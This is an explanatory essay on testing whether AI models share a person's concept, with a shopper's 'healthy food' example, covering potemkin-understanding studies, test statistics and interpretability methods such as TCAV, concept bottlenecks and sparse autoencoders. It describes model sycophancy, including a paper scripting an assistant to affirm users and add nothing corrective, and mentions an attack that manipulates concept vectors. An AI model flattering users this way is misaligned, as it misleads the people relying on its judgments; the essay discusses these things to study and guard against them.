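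Examples pin down a concept for a model only if the model generalises from them as people do. A model trained on human writing is likely to prefer "green" to "grue", but researchers have found differences on less familiar tasks. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the rules that people and AI models gave for puzzles on coloured grids. People's rules used the intended concept considerably more often. The models' rules tended to mention individual cells, rows and columns where a more general rule would describe objects, and some of these unintended rules still produced the right grid. Models also sometimes stated the intended rule but applied it wrongly.

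One correct answer is weak evidence that a model has the right rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gave reasoning models ten test grids for each puzzle. The share of puzzles a model passed fell steadily as the number of correct grids required to pass rose, so models often solved some of a puzzle's grids but failed others that followed the same rule.

### Keystone questions

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn the idea that people generalise alike into a formal condition. They start with school exams, which can show who understands a subject using a tiny fraction of the possible questions, because people misunderstand things in only a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question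 can expose the mistake.

In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each valid use of the concept and 0 to each invalid one. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations a person might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the correct interpretation. For example, suppose people only ever mean one of three things by "healthy food", and the shopper means the first.

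| Interpretation | Grilled salmon | Granola with organic sugar | Full-fat milkshake with organic sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low in added sugar (the shopper) | healthy | not healthy | not healthy |
| Low in fat | not healthy | not healthy | not healthy |
| No artificial ingredients | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| Low in added sugar, ignoring drinks (the model) | healthy | not healthy | healthy |

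The salmon rules out "low in fat" and the granola rules out "no artificial ingredients", so these two foods form a keystone set for people. The model also passes this test, but it uses a concept that no person holds and then approves the milkshake. Asking about the milkshake instead of the granola would have revealed the difference. Since either food works for testing people, an examiner used to people has no reason to prefer the milkshake.

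Mancoridis and colleagues call a case like the milkshake a *potemkin*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They show that keystone questions validly test models if models can interpret a concept in exactly the ways people can. Strictly, it is enough that every interpretation possible for a model is also possible for a person.

### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, the researchers used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as analogy; 9 game theory concepts, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The table gives average failure rates, and the last three rows count only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

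| Task | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Explain what a haiku is | 6% |
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that contains the word "gravity" | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes the first line with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When the researchers asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly said they do not.

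Individual results varied widely around the averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to generate a game-theory example. Each of these results is based on at most a dozen answers. The answer keys also varied in quality. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples to be classified, but for the biases, psychologists judged 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three of them decided each question by majority vote, and another psychologist could plausibly have disagreed.

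A single definition may be too small a keystone, so the researchers also simulated larger ones that required several correct classifications. They then counted a concept as understood if the model got ten further classifications right. The larger keystones helped only modestly, but ten out of ten is a demanding standard. A model that is right 90% of the time will meet it only 35% of the time.

A model that fails these tests may consistently apply a slightly different concept, or it may apply no single concept at all. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in separate queries whether each one was an example. The models' answers were inconsistent with what they had written 11% of the time on average. The rate was 1.5% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and 32% for GPT-4o. On game theory,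 Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were inconsistent slightly more than half the time, which is no better than guessing.

If a model consistently ignores the sugar in drinks, the shopper will notice the pattern and can add a sentence about drinks to her definition. If it approves a milkshake on Monday and rejects the same one on Tuesday, rewriting the definition may not help, and she would do better to try another model or take the majority of several answers.

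Another test used no human answer keys. Each model answered a question from a standard benchmark, wrote five related questions, answered those and graded its own answers. It also graded versions of the answers that it had been told to alter by adding a subtle error. The grades were counted as wrong 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because when an answer and its grade conflict, one of them must be wrong, and mistakes the model misses while grading aren't counted. But the test also counts a failure when a model doesn't introduce a real error and then correctly approves the answer, which may reflect poor editing more than a poor grasp of the concept.

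### Objections to the potemkin tests

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues offer no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone set. The researchers also didn't give the tasks to people, so nobody knows how large their gap between defining and using a concept would be. The post's author still doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time. The researchers present mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they selected these to illustrate the point.

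The post also says the published rates look inflated because the researchers doubled them, and it halves every figure. Halving is correct for the two automated tests and for classification, where the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. But they never doubled the rates for generation and editing, so the 40% failure rates published for those tasks are the actual rates.

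Some of the generation tasks also required more than understanding the concept. One asked for a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first action with a specified probability, which many people who can define an equilibrium would need pencil and paper to work out. A literary prompt might forbid adjectives, so a good analogy could fail because of one stray adjective. The models therefore probably misapplied the concepts themselves less often than the 40% figure suggests.

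Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, dispute the idea that a model's apparent understanding is only a facade. They argue that a language model's answer comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some more reliable than others. GPT-4o may have had a mechanism that could find a rhyme, but other mechanisms may have overridden it. The right mechanism may also have stayed inactive, worked from a garbled version of the case, or had too little computation to finish. A wrong answer cannot show which of these happened. A right answer is also ambiguous, because an unreliable mechanism may have produced it. They describe a small model that reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, but often reversed its classification when researchers replaced an actor's name with one associated with the opposite kind of review.

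A shopper doesn't have to decide whether any of this counts as understanding. On both accounts, a good explanation from the model is weak evidence that it will choose the right food. Queloz and Beckmann also give her a reason to retry a failed case, with more time for the model to reason, before she concludes that it lacks the concept. Evidence from inside the model can sometimes show more directly why it failed.

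### Results on newer models

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for self-contradiction across 491 concepts. Each model produced something with a stated property and then judged whether its output had that property. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the models averaged 0.89 when judging a single example of their own and 0.60 when judging a list of examples. Newer versions did not always do better. On the lists, GPT-5.1 scored 0.88 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.55, though each score came from few cases. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a soccer field as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then said it did not have all three attributes.

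Consistency was also a poor guide to correctness. On a set of medical mistakes by AI models that doctors had confirmed, the more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's medical knowledge. The pattern held between models but not between concepts within a model, and ten models are too few to explain it. A model that tends to say yes will also look consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate this tendency from real consistency. Still, a model can apply a wrong concept of healthy food with perfect consistency, so its self-consistency cannot replace the shopper's verdicts.

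This study did not repeat the definition test, so it does not show how far the gap between defining a concept and using it has closed since 2025. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes models' understanding in use as "real but uneven".

### A test procedure

Before she relies on the model, the shopper can test it on four kinds of material and record the results separately.

1. **Held-out cases from the intended use.** She draws foods at random from whatever the model will have to judge, such as old receipts if it will order groceries. She gives her verdicts without seeing the model's.
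2. **Hard cases.** She collects borderline foods that she has been able to decide, along with foods that are unusual in some way, and keeps them apart from the random ones.
3. **Cases written by someone else.** A friend with a different diet, or a different model, suggests foods that would not have occurred to her or her model.
4. **Tasks that use the concept.** The model defines healthy food, plans three dinners, and changes one ingredient to make an unhealthy recipe healthy and another to do the reverse. She judges the results. In a new conversation, the model then judges its own dinners.

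Tests on random cases can miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but its performance fell sharply when researchers forced the taxi to make frequent detours. The model would have scored very well on a random sample of ordinary trips. For the shopper, the equivalent of a detour might be a foreign product with an unfamiliar label, or a recipe with sugar from six ingredients.

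She should test the setup she intends to use, with the same model, instructions and kind of input. A model that does well on the names of foods may do worse on photographs of menus. If the results lead her to revise the definition, she should test the new version on different foods, since she has now used the old ones to write it.

### How many cases to test

She can use the random held-out cases to put an upper limit on how often she and the model disagree. Angluin's calculation for a proposed definition also applies to the model's verdicts. If she finds no disagreement in 60 independent random cases, she can be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is below about 5%. For n cases with no disagreements, the limit is about 3/n, so 300 cases would lower it to 1%. If there are a few disagreements, the limit is higher.

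| Random cases tested | No disagreements | One disagreement | Two disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a result this good would turn up less than one time in 20. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% takes five times as many verdicts, which is probably worthwhile for a food allergy but not for a snack.

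The cases have to be independent. Twelve yogurts in five sizes each are closer to 12 cases than to 60. The cases also have to come from the intended use, because the limit applies only to the source she sampled. A sample of 60 supermarket foods sets no limit for restaurants, which is where the grue-like concept would fail. Even within the supermarket, the sample can miss a small category. If fish makes up 3% of her purchases, there is a 16% chance that 60 random purchases will include none. If nearly everything she buys is healthy, a model that approves everything will nearly always agree with her, so she should also calculate Cohen's kappa or check the rejected foods separately.

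Borderline cases cannot supply this limit, however many she tests, because she chose them for being difficult. Suppose that 5% of her foods are borderline, and that the model disagrees with her on 30% of those and on 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% = 2.45%.

Testing only borderline foods would suggest 30%. Such a test can also overstate agreement, because a model can classify every creamy salad as she would and still reject plain yogurt.

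She could combine the two sets with a formula like the one above, but only if she knew what share of her foods are borderline and had drawn her borderline cases at random from those foods. A system that searches for the most revealing cases, or a friend trying to find the model's mistakes, does not draw at random. Her own verdicts are also least stable on borderline foods, so some of the disagreements would be her mistakes.

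### When the person's verdicts shift

All of this assumes her verdicts are fixed, which the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives reason to doubt. If she departs from her usual answer on 10% of foods, a model that applied her settled concept perfectly would agree with only 90% of her verdicts. Even if she slipped only 1% of the time, a perfect model would have a 45% chance of disagreeing with her at least once in 60 cases.

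She can estimate her own slip rate by judging some of the foods again a week later. If she slips independently on 10% of foods each time, her two sets of verdicts will match on

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

of them. A match of about 82% therefore suggests that the model can't be expected to agree with a single session's verdicts more than about 90% of the time. If her changes all run in one direction, for instance towards rejecting smoothies, she has probably changed her mind.

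She should recheck the foods on which she and the model disagree together with at least as many on which they agree, without knowing which are which. If she rechecks only the disagreements, every correction counts in the model's favour, and she won't find the mistakes that she and the model both made.

### When the person follows the model

Seeing the model's verdict can also change the user's. If they would otherwise disagree on 10% of foods and she switches to the model's verdict on half of those, she will measure a disagreement of 5%, half the true rate. The evidence on how much this happens is mixed. The interviews by Li and colleagues did not noticeably shift people's verdicts, but working on a definition may have influenced the answer key in the Agile Deliberation study.

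The simplest protection is for her to commit to a verdict before the model gives its own. To measure how much the model's verdict sways her, she could see it first for a randomly chosen half of the foods and judge the other half blind. If she agrees with the model on 95 of 100 foods in the first half and 88 of 100 in the second, the 7-point gap suggests that she was swayed, though chance alone could fairly easily produce a gap that large. She should use the blind half for the limit on disagreement.

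### When the model follows the person

The person can also influence the model's answers. A model may give the answer the person seems to want, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Mancoridis and colleagues guarded against this by mixing deliberately wrong answers in with the others, so that a model that approved everything would not earn a perfect score. Likewise, a test of the concept "healthy food" needs plenty of foods that the shopper rejects.

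A model that remembers earlier conversations has more clues to what the user thinks. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a paper on sycophancy in such models, scripts an assistant that is instructed to affirm the user's view, rephrase it and add nothing corrective. Such an assistant would agree with every verdict the shopper announced, even if its own concept differed from hers. To follow her concept, the model needs the definition and perhaps some worked examples, but it should not know what she thinks of the food it is judging. She should therefore start a new conversation for the test, turn off any memory that might contain her verdicts on the held-out foods, and ask "Is this healthy under the definition?" instead of "This is healthy, isn't it?"

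She can check for the problem by asking about the same 30 foods in two separate conversations, mentioning in one that she thinks each food is healthy and in the other that she thinks it is not. If a verdict changes with her opinion, it isn't evidence that the model shares her concept. She should also ask twice without giving an opinion, because six changed verdicts out of 30 mean little if the model changes six anyway.

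## Examining the concept inside the model

A model that passes these tests may still classify examples by a different criterion from the user's. The shopper calls a food healthy when it has little added sugar, but if nearly all the sweetened foods she tested came in packets, the model may be responding to the packet. A researcher with access to the model's internals can look for the feature its answers depend on.

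Examining a concept inside a model means examining the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while turning an input into an answer. Anyone can record and change the activations of an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma. Most commercial chatbots don't allow this, so their users have to rely on examples and counterexamples.

Testing a concept with examples is often easier than examining it inside the model. A shopper who suspects that packaging affects the model's answers can ask about the same porridge sold loose and in a packet. Internal evidence is more useful when nobody can make such a pair, or when nobody has thought of packaging as a factor.

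Findings about a concept inside a model can support three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable from the activations | A simple classifier can tell sweetened foods from unsweetened ones using only the activations | The classifier may be detecting packaging |
| The model uses the concept | Changing the activations that stand for sweetness changes the model's verdicts | The same activations may also stand for packaging |
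| The concept matches the person's | The activations sort unfamiliar and borderline foods as she would | The foods may be too easy to reveal a difference |

### Concept vectors and TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how far a model's classifications depend on a concept that the user defines with examples. For instance, a user could test whether a network's recognition of zebras depends on stripes.

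1. She collects pictures of striped things and random pictures as counterexamples, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.
2. A program fits a linear boundary between the two sets of activations. With two activations per picture, this is a straight line.
3. The concept vector, v, is the boundary's normal, which means that it is at right angles to the boundary. It points towards the striped pictures.
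4. For each zebra picture, the program calculates whether a tiny step along v would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra".
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which the step would raise it.

Let f(x) be the activations for picture x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns activations into a score for "zebra". The effect of the tiny step is the directional derivative

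S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes as each activation rises. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Then

TCAV score = number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0 / number of zebra pictures.

A score near 1 means stripes push the network towards "zebra", a score near 0 means they push it away, and a score of 0.5 means they have no consistent effect.

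### How the counterexamples change the vector

In this invented example, a shopper wants to find out how a model that classifies foods as healthy or unhealthy treats sugar. One of the model's layers has just two activations. The first rises with added sugar and the second with packaging, but she doesn't know this. She collects sweetened foods as examples, nearly all of them in packets, and fresh produce as counterexamples. The average activations are (5, 4) for the sweetened foods and (1, 1) for the produce.

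The simplest boundary runs halfway between the two averages, and its normal is the difference between them, (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the gradient of the "healthy" score for plain yogurt is (1, −2). Then S = 1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.4, so a small step along v lowers the model's "healthy" score for yogurt.

She then repeats the test with unsweetened packaged foods as the counterexamples. These average (1, 4), so the difference is (4, 0) and v = (1, 0).

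| Food the model calls healthy | Gradient of "healthy" score | S, compared with fresh produce | S, compared with unsweetened packaged foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yogurt | (1, −2) | −0.4 | 1 |
| Porridge | (1, −3) | −1.0 | 1 |
| Lentil soup | (2, −4) | −0.8 | 2 |
| Fruit smoothie | (2, −1) | 1.0 | 2 |
| Green salad | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | −1 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.2** | **0.8** |

Sugar seems to count against a food in the first test and in its favour in the second, although the model and the sweetened foods are the same in both. The first vector combined sugar with packaging, and the packaging lowered the "healthy" score. The two vectors are still similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

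*Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that this dependence is built into the method. For two common ways to calculate the vector, its expected direction is the average for the concept examples minus the average for the counterexamples. A third way gives nearly the same result under some settings. The counterexamples therefore influence the vector as much as the examples do, although users often choose the counterexamples with little thought. Schnoor and colleagues also designed an attack that manipulates the vector to push TCAV scores for chosen classes towards 0 or 1.

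Kim and colleagues had already suggested using related concepts as counterexamples, such as dots and mesh for stripes, instead of random pictures. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) describes the result as a vector from one concept to another. In this sense, the vector for "sweetened" depends on what the sweetened foods are compared with. To isolate sugar, the shopper should choose counterexamples that resemble the sweetened foods in everything but sugar, as with the two bowls of porridge with and without syrup.

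Researchers now build vectors for language models in much the same way. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) takes the activations for a word such as "Dust" and subtracts the average for 50 baseline words, such as "Jackets" and "Gondolas". For abstract concepts such as betrayal, it uses 20 sentences that express the concept and 20 that express a contrasting one. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the single-word method, with 99 baseline words. A vector for "healthy" built against baseline words like "Jackets" and "Gondolas" would probably also contain a good deal of "food".

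### Testing against random sets

Even a random collection of pictures produces a concept vector, so a TCAV score needs a check against chance. Kim and colleagues typically recalculated the vector 500 times, using a different random set of counterexamples each time. They used a two-sided t-test to see whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5, and discarded the concept if it did not. At one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

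The test detects vectors that depend on which examples happened to be drawn. It would not have helped the shopper in the invented example, because 500 different sets of fresh produce would all have mixed packaging into the vector and given a consistently low score. A statistically significant effect can also be tiny. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is about 4.5 standard errors above 0.5, but the concept makes almost no difference.

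Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) reported in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a TCAV score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random counterexamples, and confirmed this on images, text, tables and models that combine images with text. But the TCAV score often did not stabilize along with the vector. The score counts only whether S is positive, so when S is close to zero for an input, a tiny change in the vector can flip its sign.

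Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference between the averages and as many counterexamples as possible to get a stable vector, and averaging several runs of modest size to get a stable score. Neither remedy corrects a poor choice of what to sample from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found that different collections of test images led to very different explanations of the same model. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that vectors for one concept can also be inconsistent between layers, mixed up with related concepts, and dependent on where in the picture the concept appears.

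### Evidence that TCAV finds what a model uses

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a task where they could check its results. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for others. A network that relied on the captions would do badly on pictures without them, so accuracy on those pictures showed roughly what each network had learned to use. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched this estimate. By contrast, 50 people shown saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect the answer, correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

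This is good evidence that TCAV can show what a model uses when the candidates are as distinct as a picture and its caption, but sugar and packaging would be harder to separate. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network is worse at recognising added sugar than healthy food, it is unlikely to be using added sugar to decide whether a food is healthy.

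TCAV has also revealed differences between a model's concept and a person's. Using only 30 pictures of each candidate concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts when a network recognized dumbbells. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, aneurysms counted towards the "mild" grade, although doctors associate them with a higher one. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell it to give aneurysms less weight. Other researchers have used concept vectors to follow how AlphaZero learned human chess concepts.

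### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV examines a model after training. *Concept bottleneck models* build the concepts in from the start. The model first predicts a score for each named concept, then uses those scores to predict the answer:

food → scores for "added sugar", "high in fibre" and "deep-fried" → healthy or unhealthy.

Someone has to supply the concepts and, in the standard version, label every training example with them. A person can then inspect and correct the model's score for each concept. If the model gives a sweetened cereal a low score for added sugar, the shopper can raise it to 1, and the model's verdict may change. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that such models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on its tasks, and that correcting their concept scores improved accuracy substantially.

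Corrections can also serve as hints. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs before the model processes the image. That information would be hard to convey by editing pixels.

A bottleneck model's answer has to come from its concept scores, which seems to establish both that the concept is readable and that the model uses it. But *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) reports that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A model could get "wing colour" right using parts of the picture other than the wing. That finding came from methods that trace a prediction back to parts of the picture, and the caption experiment gives some reason to be careful with those methods.

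### How information leaks through the scores

The other problem, called leakage, is that a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a model gives packaged porridge 0.93 for "no added sugar" and an apple 0.97. Both scores correctly round to "yes". But if packaged foods usually score below 0.95 and fresh foods above it, the second part of the model can use the difference to detect packaging. If the shopper then corrects the porridge's score to exactly 1, she unknowingly also makes the model treat the porridge as fresh.

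*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that a model encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helped it classify the person in the picture as male. Ordinary tests may miss this kind of leakage because it can leave accuracy intact.

Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms using mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the correct final answer. There is *task leakage* if

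I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

that is, if the model's score for sugar is more informative about healthiness than sugar itself is. *Inter-concept leakage* occurs when the score for sugar is more informative about another concept, such as fibre, than the true sugar content would be.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* describes a practical test in which one classifier predicts the answer from the true concept labels and a second predicts it from the model's scores. If the second does better, its advantage must come from something other than the concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, developed a measure based directly on mutual information, but tested it mainly on artificial data.

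*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for these models, distinguishes two kinds of correction that could be compared as a further check. A user can change the predicted score for "added sugar", or change the input so that the food contains added sugar. If the score reflects only added sugar, both changes should usually lead to the same verdict.

### Whether leakage is always bad

One remedy is to replace each score with a yes or no before it reaches the second part of the model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised way to limit the information that gets through. Packaged porridge and the apple would then both count simply as "no added sugar".

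Limiting leakage reduces accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that no model can reliably identify reptiles from a list of concepts that leaves out scales. He found that models designed to limit leakage lost more accuracy than others as the list got shorter, using a standard collection of bird pictures. He argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is necessary and can be benign. He proposes training the model so that it also answers well when a person has corrected all of its concepts.

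He also argues that leakage is not what makes the explanation incomplete, because any model with missing concepts has this limitation. That argument is less convincing for a model restricted to yes/no concepts. Its answers may be worse, but a person can work out the final step from the concepts she sees. The shopper may prefer the leaky model if she wants the best possible shopping list, but the stricter one if she wants to know whether the model shares her concept.

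Comparing the two models could also improve her definition. If the leaky model agrees with her on clearly more held-out foods than the other does, her list of concepts is probably missing something, and she could look for it in the foods on which the models differ. She should still keep the list short, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found in studies with people that explanations with more than about 32 concepts were much less useful.

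Recent versions use ordinary text as the bottleneck. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier whose only input is a caption of the picture. The researchers added one characteristic concept of the correct class to the caption of each picture from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on a collection of flowers, so the classifier does use the concepts in the caption. But the researchers knew the correct class when they chose each concept, so someone who didn't know it might not get the same improvement.

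### Labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder

TCAV and bottleneck models both need someone to name the concept first, so neither can show that packaging plays a role unless someone already suspects it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction in the activations, much like a concept vector, but no name.

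An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers use language models to label them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated system for writing and scoring the labels. In the version that *Group-SAE* (2024) used, a language model sees ten texts that activate a feature and ten random ones, then describes what the feature responds to. A second model must use only that description to pick out the texts that activate the feature, in *detection* scoring, or the particular words that activate it, in *fuzzing*.

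The detection score depends heavily on the texts that do not activate the feature, and a label that is far too broad can look almost perfect if few of those texts fit it. Suppose a feature responds only to sweetened cereal, but its label is "food". The test contains 50 texts about sweetened cereal and 50 random texts, two of which are about other food. A scorer following the label accepts all 50 cereal texts and two of the others, so it is right 98% of the time. If the other 50 texts are instead about porridge, salmon and salad, the scorer accepts all 100 texts and is right 50% of the time.

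A label can also be too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of about 0.75 for both kinds of scoring. Average precision was 0.85 but recall was only 0.64, so the labels missed over a third of what activated the features. The language model had written the labels from only the strongest examples. Precision may also be inflated if most of the inactive texts were easy to rule out.

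As with a written definition, the remedy is to test the label on cases just outside it and on less typical cases inside it. Paulo and colleagues also propose scoring a label by how changing the feature affects the model's output. This showed the meaning of some features that the other scores had missed.

### AxBench's comparison of methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with simpler ones on 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had two tasks. In detection, it had to score texts containing the concept higher than texts without it. In steering, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions, usually by adding a vector to the activations as the model wrote.

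The measure of detection is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
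|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learn one vector for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Subtract the average without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | Use the feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with examples | Use the feature that best separates labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
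| Linear probe | Fit a boundary between activations, as in TCAV | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Classify the text by the words in it | 0.914 | not applicable |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering. Suppose one activation rises with both sweetness and the length of the text, while another rises with length alone. The best way to read sweetness is to subtract the second from the first. But the vector that does this also points towards shorter texts, so steering along it would change the length too. This effect may explain part of the gap between detection and steering, and it gives TCAV users a second reason, besides stability, to prefer the difference of means.

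Steering results do not prove whether a model normally uses a concept. Steering may fail because the vector represents the concept poorly, even if the model does use it. Strong enough steering towards "sweetened" might also change the model's answer about porridge even if sweetness usually doesn't affect its judgments about food.

The high detection scores also call for some caution, because counting words scored 0.914 without looking inside the model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical regularities in texts written by language models. Their tests included hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense, such as a text about a dinner date when the concept is the fruit. Hard negatives catch a method that only recognises the word, but they would not show whether a method can tell sweetened yogurt from plain.

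Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from the automatic labels used to choose features. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the feature instead, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. They acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed this up by matching SAE features to tags that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including one about cooking. They looked for features that were active on most posts with a tag and few without it. They note that if a feature meets only one of these criteria, its label is probably too broad, too narrow or slightly off. On several forums, steering with the selected features came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, a common way of retraining part of a model, but prompting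 was still better.

Features selected only because they matched a tag steered almost as well as those that had also passed a check on their influence over the output. So features that respond to a concept sometimes also influence the output, at least when they are well chosen. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches from each forum, so their result is weaker evidence about typical features. They also found that the judge sometimes gave zero to texts that were clearly about the right topic. Neither study tested a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

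An SAE's list of features may also be incomplete, so the model may represent added sugar even if the shopper finds no feature for it. If she does find a feature for packaging, she has something to test.

### Comparing the model's concept with the person's

A name for a direction in the activations, such as "sentiment", is only a researcher's guess, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers are biased towards finding familiar concepts. One way to check a name is to rank examples by their similarity to the vector. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, and the top three were pinstripes. With a vector built from pictures of female models, neckties worn by women ranked highest. The shopper could rank 200 foods by their similarity to her "healthy" vector, and if everything at the top is unpackaged, the vector has picked up packaging.

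She can then test the vector on held-out foods, including borderline ones, and compare its classifications with her own and with the model's answers. If the vector matches her classifications on 90 of 100 foods but the model's answers match on only 70, the information she cares about can be read from the activations, but the model does not fully use it when it answers. If both match on only 70, she may have built the vector from too few examples, or the model may not represent her concept along a single direction.

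Once she knows that packaging affects the verdicts, she could try to subtract a packaging vector from the activations. The AxBench results suggest first adding a sentence to the definition, such as "ignore how the food is packaged", and then asking about the loose and packaged porridge again.

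## Learning a concept that the AI has and people lack

When a shopper and a model disagree about whether a smoothie is healthy, her judgment settles what "healthy" means to her, but she can't judge examples of a concept she doesn't have. Suppose a model predicts how meals affect blood sugar better than any dietitian, and treats certain meals alike for a reason nobody has noticed. The shopper can't say which other meals belong with them or think of a counterexample, and any definition she wrote would use only ideas she already has.

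The roles therefore reverse, and the model supplies the cases and the answers while the person takes the test on held-out cases. Agreeing with the model is only useful if the model is right, so the best evidence of learning is an improvement in her later decisions, such as choosing meals that keep her blood sugar steadier. Chess suits this kind of experiment because programs have long played better than any person and because ratings measure how well someone plays.

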